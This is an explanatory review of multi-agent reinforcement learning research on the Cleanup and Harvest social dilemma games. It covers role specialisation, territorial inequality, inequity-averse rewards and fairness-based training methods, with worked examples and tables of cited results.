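Learners also specialise in games with no temptation to free-ride. An early example comes from Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Individual specialization in multi-task environments with multiagent reinforcement learners*. Their agents, loosely modelled on ants, carried items from a first area to a second (task 1) and from the second to a third (task 2). Both tasks earned a reward, and each agent learned independently. For an agent that did the tasks t₁ and t₂ times, the researchers defined specialisation as

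S = |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

An agent that does one task 90 times and the other 10 times has S = 0.8. On an 8 by 8 grid, two agents shared both tasks evenly, while six agents divided them much less evenly. The paper is short and reports a few illustrative runs, and one of its two learning algorithms had trouble converging. That algorithm reduced every agent's random exploration on the same schedule, so all the agents became predictable at once and could not adjust to one another. The trend towards specialisation was clearer with the other algorithm, which let each agent explore at its own rate.

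In a far larger test, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025, *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*) trained pairs of agents in 3,200 kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked, where both agents receive the same reward for each soup. They scored each pair from 0, if both agents did the same mix of jobs, to 1, if their jobs did not overlap. In the best training runs, about 75% of pairs scored at least 0.5, and nearly half scored above 0.9.

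Some of this specialisation was useful. If a kitchen has one pot or a narrow passage, two cooks who each make whole soups get in each other's way. In a controlled set of small kitchens, pairs specialised less where the researchers' model predicted a larger gain from working in parallel, with a correlation of −0.67. But agents also specialised more in larger kitchens, even when two generalists would in theory have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a specialist has fewer routes and objects to learn, so agents can easily learn to specialise and then fail to learn anything better. Fixed roles in Cleanup could arise the same way, so finding them does not prove that they are the most efficient arrangement. The Overcooked model does not cover agents that swap roles.

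### Separate and shared networks

Agents can develop lasting differences in their weights only if each has its own network. A lucky visit to the river then makes one agent more likely to clean without changing the others' weights. If all the agents run copies of one network, the same visit makes every agent more likely to clean, so differences in experience cannot build up in the weights.

Agents that share a network can still do different things at the same moment because they see different parts of the map. The agent by the river cleans while the agent under the trees eats. They can also choose differently by chance, but this divides the work unreliably. If five agents each go to the river with probability 0.4, two go on average, but exactly two go only 35% of the time, and nobody goes 8% of the time.

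For roles to last, a shared network needs some input that tells the agents apart. The simplest is an identity number added to each agent's observation, so that the network can learn a different policy for each agent. Letting agents see each other can also work. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) showed this with two agents rewarded for covering two separate goals. Agents that shared a network and could not see each other both headed for the midpoint between the goals. As the agents' sensor range increased, they learned to split up, and the advantage of separate networks shrank. A network with memory could do something similar by having each agent continue the job it had already begun.

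*SocialJax* supports both shared and separate networks, and its main training curves come from shared networks, which train faster. Guo and colleagues note that separate networks keep agents from all converging on the same conventions. If roles don't appear in an experiment with a shared network, the cause may be the sharing rather than the game.

### When differences raise a team's reward

Amir and colleagues also worked out when a team can earn more if its members behave differently. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among M tasks. An inner rule, T, combines all the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task. An outer rule, U, combines the scores into the team's reward:

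R = U(T₁, T₂, …, T_M)

The researchers define the heterogeneity gain as the difference between the best reward when each agent may choose how to divide its effort and the best reward when all agents must divide it in the same way.

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the largest effort that either agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If the agents must behave alike, they do best by splitting their effort evenly, which gives a reward of 0.5. If each agent takes a different task, the reward is 1. The gain from specialising is therefore 0.5, and agents that learned this game by trial and error achieved a gain of 0.504.

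Whether differences between agents raise the reward depends on the curvature of the two rules. The inner rule is Schur-convex if a task's score rises when the same total effort is concentrated in fewer agents, and Schur-concave if the score falls. Amir and colleagues proved that differences raise the reward if the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with every task's score, unless the best plan for identical agents puts all of them on a single task. If the inner rule is Schur-concave, the gain is zero.

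When the score is the sum of a function of each agent's effort, it is enough to check whether that function is convex, like a square, or concave, like a square root. In the next table, the two agents, the two tasks and the outer rule stay the same, and only the inner rule changes.

| Score of a task | Reward if both agents split their effort evenly | Reward if each agent takes one task |
|---|---|---|
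| Largest effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of squared efforts | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of efforts | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots of efforts | 1.41 | 1 |

The opposite holds for the outer rule. A rule such as the minimum favours differences between agents because it rewards even coverage of the tasks. Under a rule such as the maximum, only the best task counts, so the agents may as well all work on that one.

Cleanup has both features to some degree. Apples need a clean river to grow, and someone must be in the orchard to eat them, so the group does badly if it neglects either job. An agent also cannot be in both places at once. In the version of the model where each agent must choose one task at a time, a team can do better when its agents differ, even if a task's score is just the average effort, because identical agents would leave one task undone.

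But this result is about the team's reward at each moment. It doesn't require the same agents to clean all the time, since a group that swaps jobs every 200 steps also has agents doing different things at every moment. It also doesn't show whether selfish agents would learn to divide the work this way. Amir and colleagues leave open how the rules of movement affect the gain, and these rules matter in Cleanup because agents that swap jobs have to walk to their new ones.

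### What taking turns would cost

To estimate how much time agents might lose by switching roles, suppose five agents play for 1,000 steps, the river needs two cleaners at all times, and the walk between river and orchard takes 10 steps. With fixed roles, agents 1 and 2 clean throughout and nobody walks. If the cleaners eat nothing and each harvester eats 100 apples, G is 0.4, as before.

If the episode is split into five shifts of 200 steps, and the pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,1}, {2,3} and {4,5} clean in that order, each agent cleans for two shifts and harvests for three. At each of the four changeovers, two agents walk to the orchard and two walk to the river. The 16 walks take 160 of the group's 5,000 agent-steps, or 3.2%.

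If every shift yields the same number of apples and the harvesters share them equally, G falls from 0.4 to about 0. A slight inequality remains because agent 3 makes four walks and the others make three. If all the walking comes out of harvesting time and agents eat at the same rate as before, agent 3 gets 56 apples and the others get 57 each, so G is 0.003. The total drops from 300 to 284, a loss of 5.3%.

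The order of the shifts also affects how much agents walk. With the pairs {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5}, {5,1}, only one cleaner changes at a time, which halves the walking to 1.6% of agent-steps. Running the original rota twice, with shorter shifts of 100 steps, raises the share to 7.2%.

By this calculation, sharing the work equally adds little walking time, so walking time alone cannot explain why groups settle into fixed roles. The calculation leaves out three harder problems, one of which is coordination. Jaques and colleagues point out that agents in Cleanup have to time their cleaning and harvesting well and give the cleaners a chance to eat. The rota works only if every agent knows whose turn it is, but an agent in the orchard may not be able to see the river or who is there.

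Another reason is that taking turns requires memory. An agent that reacts only to what it sees now cannot tell whether it has already done its two shifts. It needs a record of the past, or at least a clock and an identity number, and it must have learned to do both jobs well.

Agents also have an incentive to skip cleaning shifts. An agent that stays in the orchard for 200 extra steps eats about 20 more apples if the supply holds up, while all five agents share the damage from a dirtier river. Discounting strengthens this incentive because, with γ = 0.99, an apple that an agent can eat only after a 200-step shift is worth 0.13 of an apple now. A rota therefore needs something to discourage skipping, such as a penalty, an intrinsic reward or a reputation to protect.

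## Harvest: how territory makes some agents rich

A group in Harvest can keep its apples growing without taking turns if some agents keep the others away from the apples. In the 2017 study that introduced the equality score, Perolat and colleagues found that independent learners can discover this by trial and error. An agent that held a territory harvested it sustainably and earned more than the agents it kept out.

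### Twelve agents with a time-out beam

The study put twelve agents in the commons game. Each agent trained its own small network by deep Q-learning, a method that estimates how much discounted reward will follow each possible action. The agent took the action with the highest estimate, except when it moved at random. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% during training. The networks had no memory, and each agent saw all the others as identical, so it could not remember who had overeaten or whose turn it was.

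The game's time-out beam was five cells wide and removed its target for 25 steps. A hit didn't directly change any agent's reward, but the target couldn't eat while it was gone, and the shooter lost the time it spent chasing and aiming.

The researchers tracked four measures during training, for N agents in episodes of T steps:

- Efficiency (U) is the total reward of all agents divided by T.
- Equality (E) is 1 − G.
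- Sustainability (S) is the average time at which agents eat. The calculation first averages each agent's eating times and then averages over the agents.
- Peace (P) is the average number of agents in play, or NT minus all the steps that agents spend in time-out, divided by T.

If agents eat at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode, S is about 500. If they eat steadily but strip the map by step 400, S is about 200. S does not depend on how much they eat, so interpreting it also requires U. With twelve agents, a P of 9 means that three are in time-out at any moment, which takes 120 hits per episode.

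### Plenty, depletion and recovery

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random and eating what they came across, which left enough apples for regrowth, and efficiency was already near its peak. They then learned to head for dense patches and to stop firing the beam, which gained them nothing while food was plentiful, so peace rose.

From about episode 900, the agents were good enough at harvesting to strip the map of apples, and in a typical episode from this phase none were left by about step 500. At the worst point, the agents ate less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

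Recovery began around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, an agent that removed a rival could eat the apples it would have taken, so agents learned to fire. As training continued, they fired even when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

Conflict helped because it reduced the number of agents eating at once. If three of twelve agents are in time-out, demand for apples falls by a quarter and the patches have longer to regrow, even if none of the remaining agents holds back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended considerably lower, and agents often exhausted the apples before the episode was over. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) describes the 2017 recovery as the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

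The agents also had reason to fight more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for groups that mixed agents that tagged others with agents that did not. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture, so the stable outcome was for all twelve to tag. But the average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. (One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Perolat and colleagues thought that the curve peaked at six.)

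### One agent with a beam

The researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to find out whether an agent would hold a territory. That agent learned to control an area and drive the others out. Across repeated runs, it moved around a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It generally kept the apples in its area growing, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

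An owner has reason to spare apples. Suppose one apple is left in an isolated two-by-two block. Under the rules of the commons game, each of the three empty spots regrows an apple with probability 0.01 per step, so the block produces about 0.03 apples per step as long as nobody eats the last one. With γ = 0.99, that supply is worth 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 points now to an agent that gets all of it. Eating the last apple brings one point and ends the supply, so the owner should leave it.

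If twelve agents have an equal chance at each new apple, the same supply is worth only 0.25 points to each of them. Eating the last apple is then the better choice, even if the other eleven would have spared it. By this calculation, eating it becomes the better choice once three agents share the block.

### Walls, entrances and a rich corner

The single beam gave one agent an advantage by design. In the next experiment, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents tag and changed the map instead. They built four maps, three of which had walls around four regions of apples. The first, third and fourth maps in the table had apples in the same places, so they differed only in their walls.

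| Map | Access to each region | Advantage of the early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | One entrance | Faded |
| Single entrance, one richer region | One entrance, with apples closer together in the top left region | Lasted |
| Several entrances | Three entrances | None |
| No interior walls | Open | None |

Equality was lower on maps where agents could exclude one another more easily. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the reward for a long time. Some inequality is likely whenever there are fewer defensible regions than agents. If four of twelve agents each held one region and earned the same reward, while the other eight got nothing, G would be 0.67 and E 0.33.

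To see whether early success lasted, the researchers picked the agent that earned most in the first 1,000 episodes on each map and followed its reward through the rest of training. This method exaggerates the leader's early advantage, some of which may be luck. But the researchers found no such advantage when they used the same method on the two maps with easier access, so luck is unlikely to explain the results on the other two.

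### Passing and persistent inequality

The two single-entrance maps each produced a rich agent, but probably for different reasons. On the map with equal regions, the leader had learned to defend a region before the others did. Any agent that later learned to defend a different region could do as well, so more training could remove the advantage. On the map with a richer region, an agent that defended one of the poorer regions perfectly would still earn less than the owner of the rich one. More training would not remove that gap, but a different map or a rule about access could.

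The study does not explain how the leader on the unequal map kept rivals out for so long. Every episode starts over, so the leader had to win its position again. It may have had more practice than any rival at defending the rich region, because it was usually the one inside.

When one agent's lead fades, the others may have caught up, or a different agent may have taken the leader's place, leaving each episode as unequal as before. To tell which happened, a researcher has to track every agent's return as well as E.

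### Owners and cleaners

In this study, inequality in Harvest comes from exclusion. The excluded agents do nothing for the owner except stay away. When roles are fixed in Cleanup, inequality comes from a division of labour in which the poor agents do the work that feeds the rich ones. Either group could have a G of 0.4, but the remedies differ. A designer could reward the cleaners or rotate their work in Cleanup, but would have to share out access to the apples in Harvest.

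A territory's owner preserves apples that a crowd would have destroyed, and also eats most of them. Perolat and colleagues found both inequality and conservation in defended territories, but they compared the four maps on equality, so their comparison does not show that the most unequal maps produced the most apples.

### Territories among people

Experiments with people suggest that territories can preserve a resource without making a few people rich. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), 33 groups of five students collected tokens on a shared screen, where an empty cell refilled faster if more of its neighbours held tokens. With open access, the groups stripped the screen in 82 seconds on average and collected 180 tokens per person. At a steadier pace, they would have collected about 540 each.

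In the second round, some groups divided the screen into five plots. The computer caught thieves 10% of the time and fined them. Groups that had voted for plots collected 278 tokens per person, and their tokens lasted 290 seconds. Groups that had voted against plots collected 178 per person, and their tokens lasted 86 seconds. Plots that the experimenters imposed worked about as well as those chosen by vote. Every student got a plot of the same size, whereas the agents in the commons game had to seize and defend theirs.

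When Janssen and colleagues restored open access in the third round, groups that had experienced plots collected more than in the first round, but the shares within each group were less equal. Students who had voted for plots kept harvesting cautiously, which left more tokens for those who had voted against them. In the first round, too, groups with more unequal harvests collected more in total, because their slowest members gave the tokens time to regrow. Similarly, when one agent in Harvest never learns to eat, the apples have more time to regrow and the group collects more in total.

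People can also agree on territories by talking. *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008) describes groups that quickly depleted a similar resource when they could not communicate, while groups that met face to face informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. Some fisheries also rely on territories, and Perolat and colleagues cite research on lobster fishing in Maine and Northumberland. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' study could not negotiate, so they could establish borders only by force.

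### What later experiments found

Later experiments have confirmed only parts of the 2017 result. One reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues asked for the code and the number of runs behind the main training curves. The reviewer also questioned the argument that a time-out beam is more realistic than a fine, since the two create different incentives.

The best-supported part of this account is that selfish learners deplete the apples. They have since done so in several versions of Harvest, and Guo and colleagues found in *OpenSocialJax* that language models do not fully solve the problem either.

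The recovery is less reliable. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-learning, though they show only one run. When they switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from recent experience, the agents depleted the apples and never recovered under any settings the researchers tried. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once all the agents are greedy, PPO has only greedy behaviour to learn from. Deep Q-learning also replays older experience, which may include episodes from before the collapse.

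However, Q-learners do not always recover. Wu trained ten independent Q-learners with a time-out beam and repeated the experiment ten times. Without a reputation system, their average return peaked near 67 apples and then fell to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Training continued beyond episode 5,000, long after the 2017 agents had recovered. The two studies used different maps and group sizes, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

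The evidence on whether walls help is also mixed. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues report returns of 81 for selfish agents on the map with single-entrance rooms and 80 on the open map, so the chance to defend a room hardly helped. Agents that valued only the others' rewards reached 310 with rooms and 255 on the open map. The selfish agents may have failed because of the training method, a form of PPO. If they also shared one network, as in the paper's main PPO training curves, no agent could have learned to defend a room before the others did.

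Walls did slow the damage in the same study. On the open map, one defector was enough to severely cut the other agents' returns. With two closed rooms, it took more than one, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

The designers of Melting Pot built territory into their single-entrance map. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) explains that an agent controlling an entrance has an incentive not to overharvest, and its tests include bots that usually avoid overharvesting. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) adds that agents could in principle take turns harvesting and do just as well with less inequality. Its authors had never seen agents learn to do this, and they note that their scoring, which counts only average return, would not reward it.

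Agents can divide territory without force. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes programs that a language model wrote for Gathering, a related apple-collecting game with a tagging beam. The best program assigned each cell of the map to the agent with the shortest path to it and redrew the borders as agents moved. Its agents never fired the beam, and together they earned more than agents under another program, which used fixed strips of land and spent time on combat.

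## Agents that dislike unequal rewards

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind tried to make agents cooperate in Cleanup and Harvest by giving them an aversion to inequality. They added an intrinsic reward that penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others, and left the rules of the games unchanged. Hughes and colleagues (2025) describe penalties for earning more as one of the first methods that made agents cooperate in Cleanup. The agents in the 2018 groups still divided the cleaning unevenly, with two out of five doing large amounts of it while the others mostly ate.

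### Envy and guilt as a formula

The intrinsic reward comes from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum to hand to a stranger. Most people hand over between 10% and 50%, although they could keep it all. If player i receives rᵢ in a group of N, the model gives that player a utility of

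Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far player i is behind each player who earned more, and the second how far player i is ahead of each player who earned less. Hughes and colleagues (2018) compare the two penalties to envy and guilt, so α is the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that envy is usually stronger. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

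In the fixed-roles group with returns of (0, 0, 100, 100, 100), each cleaner is 100 behind three agents, so its envy penalty is 5/4 × 300 = 375 and its utility is −375. Each harvester is 100 ahead of two agents, so its guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 200 = 2.5 and its utility is 97.5. If the agents took turns and each earned 60, each would have a utility of 60, so a harvester would prefer fixed roles. It would prefer turn-taking only if β were above 0.8.

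### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The economists' formula compares one payoff per player, but in Cleanup and Harvest agents eat at different moments. Two agents that each eat one apple every ten steps would look unequal at almost every step on which either of them ate. Hughes and colleagues (2018) therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

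Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that controls how fast old rewards fade. At every step, each agent receives its game reward minus envy and guilt penalties calculated from the smoothed rewards. The agents also observe everyone's smoothed rewards, which ordinary agents in these games cannot see.

Smoothing greatly increases the effect of a small β, because the agent is penalised for the same apple at many steps. Suppose γλ = 0.96 and β = 0.05. An apple adds 1 to the eater's smoothed reward, and this addition shrinks by 4% per step, so over time it sums to 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. If the eater is ahead of two cleaners and level with the other two agents, its guilt penalty for the apple totals 0.05/4 × 2 × 25 = 0.625. The apple gives a reward of 1, so eating it still yields a net gain of 0.375. If β were 0.1, the penalty would be 1.25, and the agent would do better not to eat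 the apple.

The researchers tested the two penalties in three small games where two agents were in separate rooms and could press buttons. Selfish agents never pressed them. Guilt-prone agents gave apples away, even when this could only reduce their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, though this gained them nothing in the game.

### Why guilt produced two cleaners

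In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents collected far more apples than groups of selfish agents. Hughes and colleagues (2018) explain that cleaning the river is the fastest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it makes apples grow for others to eat. An agent can discover this by trial and error, without first learning that cleaning will eventually bring it more apples too.

The researchers plotted the group's total cleaning and how equal its rewards were, so neither curve shows how many agents cleaned. The evidence for two regular cleaners comes from a video and the researchers' description of the runs.

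The formula helps to explain how a dislike of inequality can lead to fixed cleaners. A guilt-prone agent receives no penalty for being behind, so a cleaner that eats less than everyone else has no incentive from its intrinsic reward to take a turn in the orchard. The harvesters are penalised for being ahead, but in the example above they still gain 0.375 from each apple.

The penalty also depends mainly on recent rewards. With γλ = 0.96, an apple's weight falls to 0.13 after 50 steps and 0.02 after 100. Suppose that two of five agents always clean while the other three eat 100 apples each. The three eaters lose 62.5 each to the guilt penalty, a total of 187.5. If all five agents instead rotate in 200-step shifts and eat 60 apples each, they lose about 37.5 each, which is again about 187.5 in total. The total hardly changes because two agents are still cleaning and three are still eating at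 any moment. The equality score would rise from 0.6 to 1, because it covers the whole episode.

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues (2018) analyse guilt in a large group where each defector earns d in the short term and each cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If x of the N agents cooperate, a defector's payoff after guilt is

d − β(d − c)x/N

The appendix uses α for this weight. A defector's guilt penalty grows as more of the others cooperate, because the defector is ahead of more agents. Its payoff drops below c once the share of cooperators exceeds 1/β, which can happen only if β is above 1. In the smoothed version, the 25-fold multiplication raises the weight from 0.05 to an effective 1.25, so the threshold would be 80% of the group.

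This analysis explains why guilt works only if several agents happen to start cooperating early in training, as they do in Cleanup. It does not explain why the number of cleaners settled at two, since the analysis alone implies that a group would move towards either no cooperators or all cooperators. The long-term payoffs probably explain this number, since an extra cleaner gains little once the river is fairly clean.

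### Why envy worked in Harvest and failed in Cleanup

Envy had the opposite pattern of results. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that ate too much. If a rival's smoothed reward is 2 points above the envious agent's and α = 5, the envious agent loses 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 points at every step. A single shot of the beam takes 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from the rival, which puts the rival behind for dozens of steps. The envious agent therefore gains by fining, and the rival learns to eat less.

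This policing lowers the collective return by 51 points per hit, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues (2018) plotted apples eaten separately from collective return and call the cooperation "grossly inefficient" because fines used up so much of the gain. Laboratory experiments with people have found similar losses.

In Cleanup, envy did not increase cooperation. A fine can make eating less attractive, but while an agent that stops eating in Harvest is already cooperating, one that stops eating in Cleanup may do something other than clean. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. The amount an agent can safely eat there depends on the exact arrangement of nearby apples, which changes quickly, so guilt is a noisy signal of when to hold back.

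Both penalties depended on timing. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared. Envy in Harvest led to effective policing only if the penalty arrived while others were overharvesting. This supports the researchers' view that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because a gap in rewards opens as soon as somebody eats, while the damage from greed comes too late for an agent to connect it with its cause.

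### Exploitation, starvation and unequal agents

Hughes and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that guilt-prone agents are "quite exploitable". An agent without guilt can eat as many apples as it likes without a penalty. The guilt-prone agents earn less than it does, so their own penalties give them no reason to stop cleaning for it. In the experiments, guilt resolved the dilemma only when a large proportion of the group had it. The researchers also note that their agents react to past rewards instead of predicting future ones, and that a designer has to choose the right mixture of agents, especially in games with unequal players.

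The strength of the penalty also proved hard to choose. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents of the 2018 kind with a newer learning algorithm. In Cleanup, agents with strong guilt collected no apples in any trial run, so the researchers had to use a weak penalty. They explain that an agent that has just eaten appears far better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

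Inequity-averse agents did worse in Harvest. Groups of seven averaged a collective return of −1,935, equivalent to about 38 hits per episode, because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. Envy had produced a sustainable outcome in the 2018 game, so its success depends on details such as the group size, the map or the training method, but it is unclear which of these mattered.

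Inequity aversion causes a different problem when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, put ten agents in Harvest and gave five of them 0.5 points per apple and the other five 1.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

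Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent with its own record. They rescale an agent's smoothed reward so that its lowest value so far becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then apply the envy and guilt formula to the rescaled values. The designer can also set stronger penalties for agents with more influence on the game, and agents that meet can pass on estimates of how others are doing. In Harvest, both types of agent then took part in the harvest and zapped each other less.

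The researchers tested this rescaling on Harvest and a coin-collecting game, but it might work less well in Cleanup. If a permanent cleaner eats a single apple, its value reaches its highest level so far and rescales to 1. A harvester halfway between its own lowest and highest values has 0.5, so the formula would treat the cleaner as better off. Rescaling removes differences that the designer built in, but it can also remove differences that arise because some agents do all the cleaning.

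### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei and colleagues gave agents two preferences, one for the other agent's reward and one for equality. Their agents also look forward, comparing the returns that each agent can expect instead of recent rewards. For two agents with non-negative returns, the utility is

u = (a × R_self^ρ + (1 − a) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The selfishness coefficient a is the weight on the agent's own return. The fairness coefficient ρ is at most 1, and lower values mean a stronger dislike of inequality. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in the formula this is true of ρ = 1, where u is a plain weighted average.)

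The formula shows why altruism alone may make one agent willing to do all the cleaning while another eats. In Cleanup, the researchers used a = 0.3, so the other agent's return counts for more than twice as much as the agent's own. Suppose one agent cleans while the other eats 100 apples. If ρ = 1, the cleaner's utility is 70, more than the 50 it would get if each ate 50. With the researchers' value of ρ = 0.2, the cleaner's utility is only 16.8 and the eater's is 0.2, so both would prefer an equal split.

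The researchers trained pairs of agents ten times with each method, in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. The table gives the average results. For two agents, the researchers' versions of the equality scores convert directly into shares, so the table also shows the larger agent share of the apples and of the cleaning.

| Agents | Apples per 1,000 steps | Equality of rewards | Larger share of the apples | Equality of cleaning (M) | Larger share of the cleaning |
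|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 62% | 0.74 | 63% |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.22 | 89% |
| Rewarded for the group's average | 180 | 0.06 | 97% | 0 | 100% |
| Selfish | 120 | 0.34 | 83% | 0 | 100% |

Agents that received the group's average reward cleaned almost as often as the altruism-and-fairness agents, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Together they collected 42% fewer apples, after subtracting any fines. The researchers counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode. Both altruism-and-fairness agents were cleaners in nine runs out of ten, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse agents. When the beam always worked, this happened in six runs for altruism-and-fairness agents and three for inequity-averse agents.

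Inequity aversion equalised rewards much more than work. Wei and colleagues observed that it mainly led the free-rider to leave some apples for the cleaner, and that the group did not clean more. In separate tests, lowering a increased total cleaning, although rewards and work both became very unequal when a was extremely small. Lowering ρ made rewards and work more equal and hardly changed total cleaning.

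In Harvest, pairs with both preferences collected 720 apples per 1,000 steps, compared with 430 for inequity-averse agents and 490 for selfish agents. All methods had equality scores of at least 0.88, so the gain came from restraint and had little to do with fairness. This comparison used only one random seed per method. The researchers note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, which could leave them open to the same exploitation as guilt-prone agents.

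### Adjusting the direction of learning

Fairness can also enter through the training step, without any change to the rewards. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, have each agent estimate both its own expected return and the group's average. For each of the two, the agent calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its network raises that quantity fastest. The algorithm then compares the directions:

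1. If the two gradients do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted mixture of them. The weight on the group's gradient was 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest.
2. If they conflict and the agent expects to earn less than the average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would lower the group's return.
3. If they conflict and the agent expects to earn more than the average, it follows the group's gradient after removing the part that would lower its own return.

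Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Suppose a network has only two weights, the agent's own gradient is (1, 0), and the group's is (−1, 2). Following either gradient would harm the other objective. An agent that is worse off than average would move in the direction (0.8, 0.4), which raises its own return and, for a small enough step, leaves the group's unchanged. An agent that is better off would move in the direction (0, 2), which raises the group's return without lowering its own.

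Kim and Sycara tested this with four agents in a Cleanup map that made unequal roles likely, because agents 0 and 1 always started near the waste and agents 2 and 3 near the apples. When all four learned from the group's average reward, agent 0 mostly cleaned and agent 3 took nearly all the apples. With the adjusted gradients, the four agents had fairly similar returns. The worst-off agent's return was higher than under any other method tested, and the average return was about as high as with the group's average reward.

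In Harvest, agents 0 and 1 started near the apples and the other two started farther away. With training on the group's reward, the two distant agents earned less, but the new method again brought the four agents' returns close together. The Gini coefficients, averaged over four runs, were as follows.

| What the agents learned from | Gini in Cleanup | Gini in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.522 | 0.136 |
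| Group's average reward | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed mixture of own and group gradients | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| Conflict-aware adjustment | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Inequity-averse agents had the lowest Gini in Harvest, but they collected few apples, so this mostly meant that they all had low rewards. Both inequity-averse and selfish agents failed to learn Cleanup. Compared with using the group's reward in Cleanup, mixing the two gradients lowered the Gini from 0.558 to 0.266, which was most of the improvement. Handling conflicts lowered it only slightly further.

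The researchers proved that an agent's expected return and the group's average converge to the same value if conflicts keep occurring and some other conditions hold. They acknowledge that conflicts may stop in practice. The final Gini of 0.223 in Cleanup suggests that returns were still some way from equal. A group of four would have that Gini if two agents earned about 2.6 times as much as the other two.

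### From the total to the worst-off agent

Kim and Sycara judged their agents by the average, the geometric mean and the minimum of their returns. All three are special cases of α-fairness, a family of measures from research on computer networks, where engineers have to divide bandwidth among users. (This α has nothing to do with the strength of envy.) An agent with return x contributes

U_α(x) = x^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or ln x if α = 1

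and the group's score is the sum of these contributions. If α = 0, the score is simply the total return. As α rises, an extra apple counts for less if it goes to an agent that already has many. With α = 1, the group with the highest geometric mean scores best, and as α tends to infinity only the worst-off agent matters.

The table shows the change by comparing a group with returns of (10, 10, 150, 150, 150) to one where all five agents earn 60. It converts each score into the return that would give the same score if every agent earned it.

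| α | Unequal group, total 470 | Equal group, total 300 | Which group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 60 | Unequal |
| 0.5 | 74 | 60 | Unequal |
| 1 | 51 | 60 | Equal |
| 1.5 | 32 | 60 | Equal |
| Towards infinity | 10 | 60 | Equal |

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained all agents to maximise this score for the group. In each update, the algorithm divides each agent's expected gain by its expected return raised to the power α (with a small constant added to prevent division by zero). A gain for an agent that expects a return of 10 counts 15 times as much as the same gain for one that expects 150 when α = 1, and 58 times as much when α = 1.5.

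The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each takes account of the changes earlier agents have made. The researchers proved that, in an idealised version, the score never falls and the policies approach a point where no agent can raise it by changing alone. That point may not be the fairest, because a fixed cleaner and a fixed harvester may have to change together before either change helps. The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, which rules out fines, and that agents see the whole state of the game.

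The experiments used α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Harvest, the α-fair agents seemed to collect slightly more apples than agents trained on the total return, with lower Gini coefficients. A higher α made returns more equal in most cases. In Cleanup, a higher α also made returns more equal, but the gain in apples was minimal. The simpler of the two new algorithms had sharp drops in performance during training at α = 1.5. Xu and colleagues explain that when α is above 1, learning depends heavily on the worst-off agents, so the whole group's training becomes unstable if those agents fail to explore.

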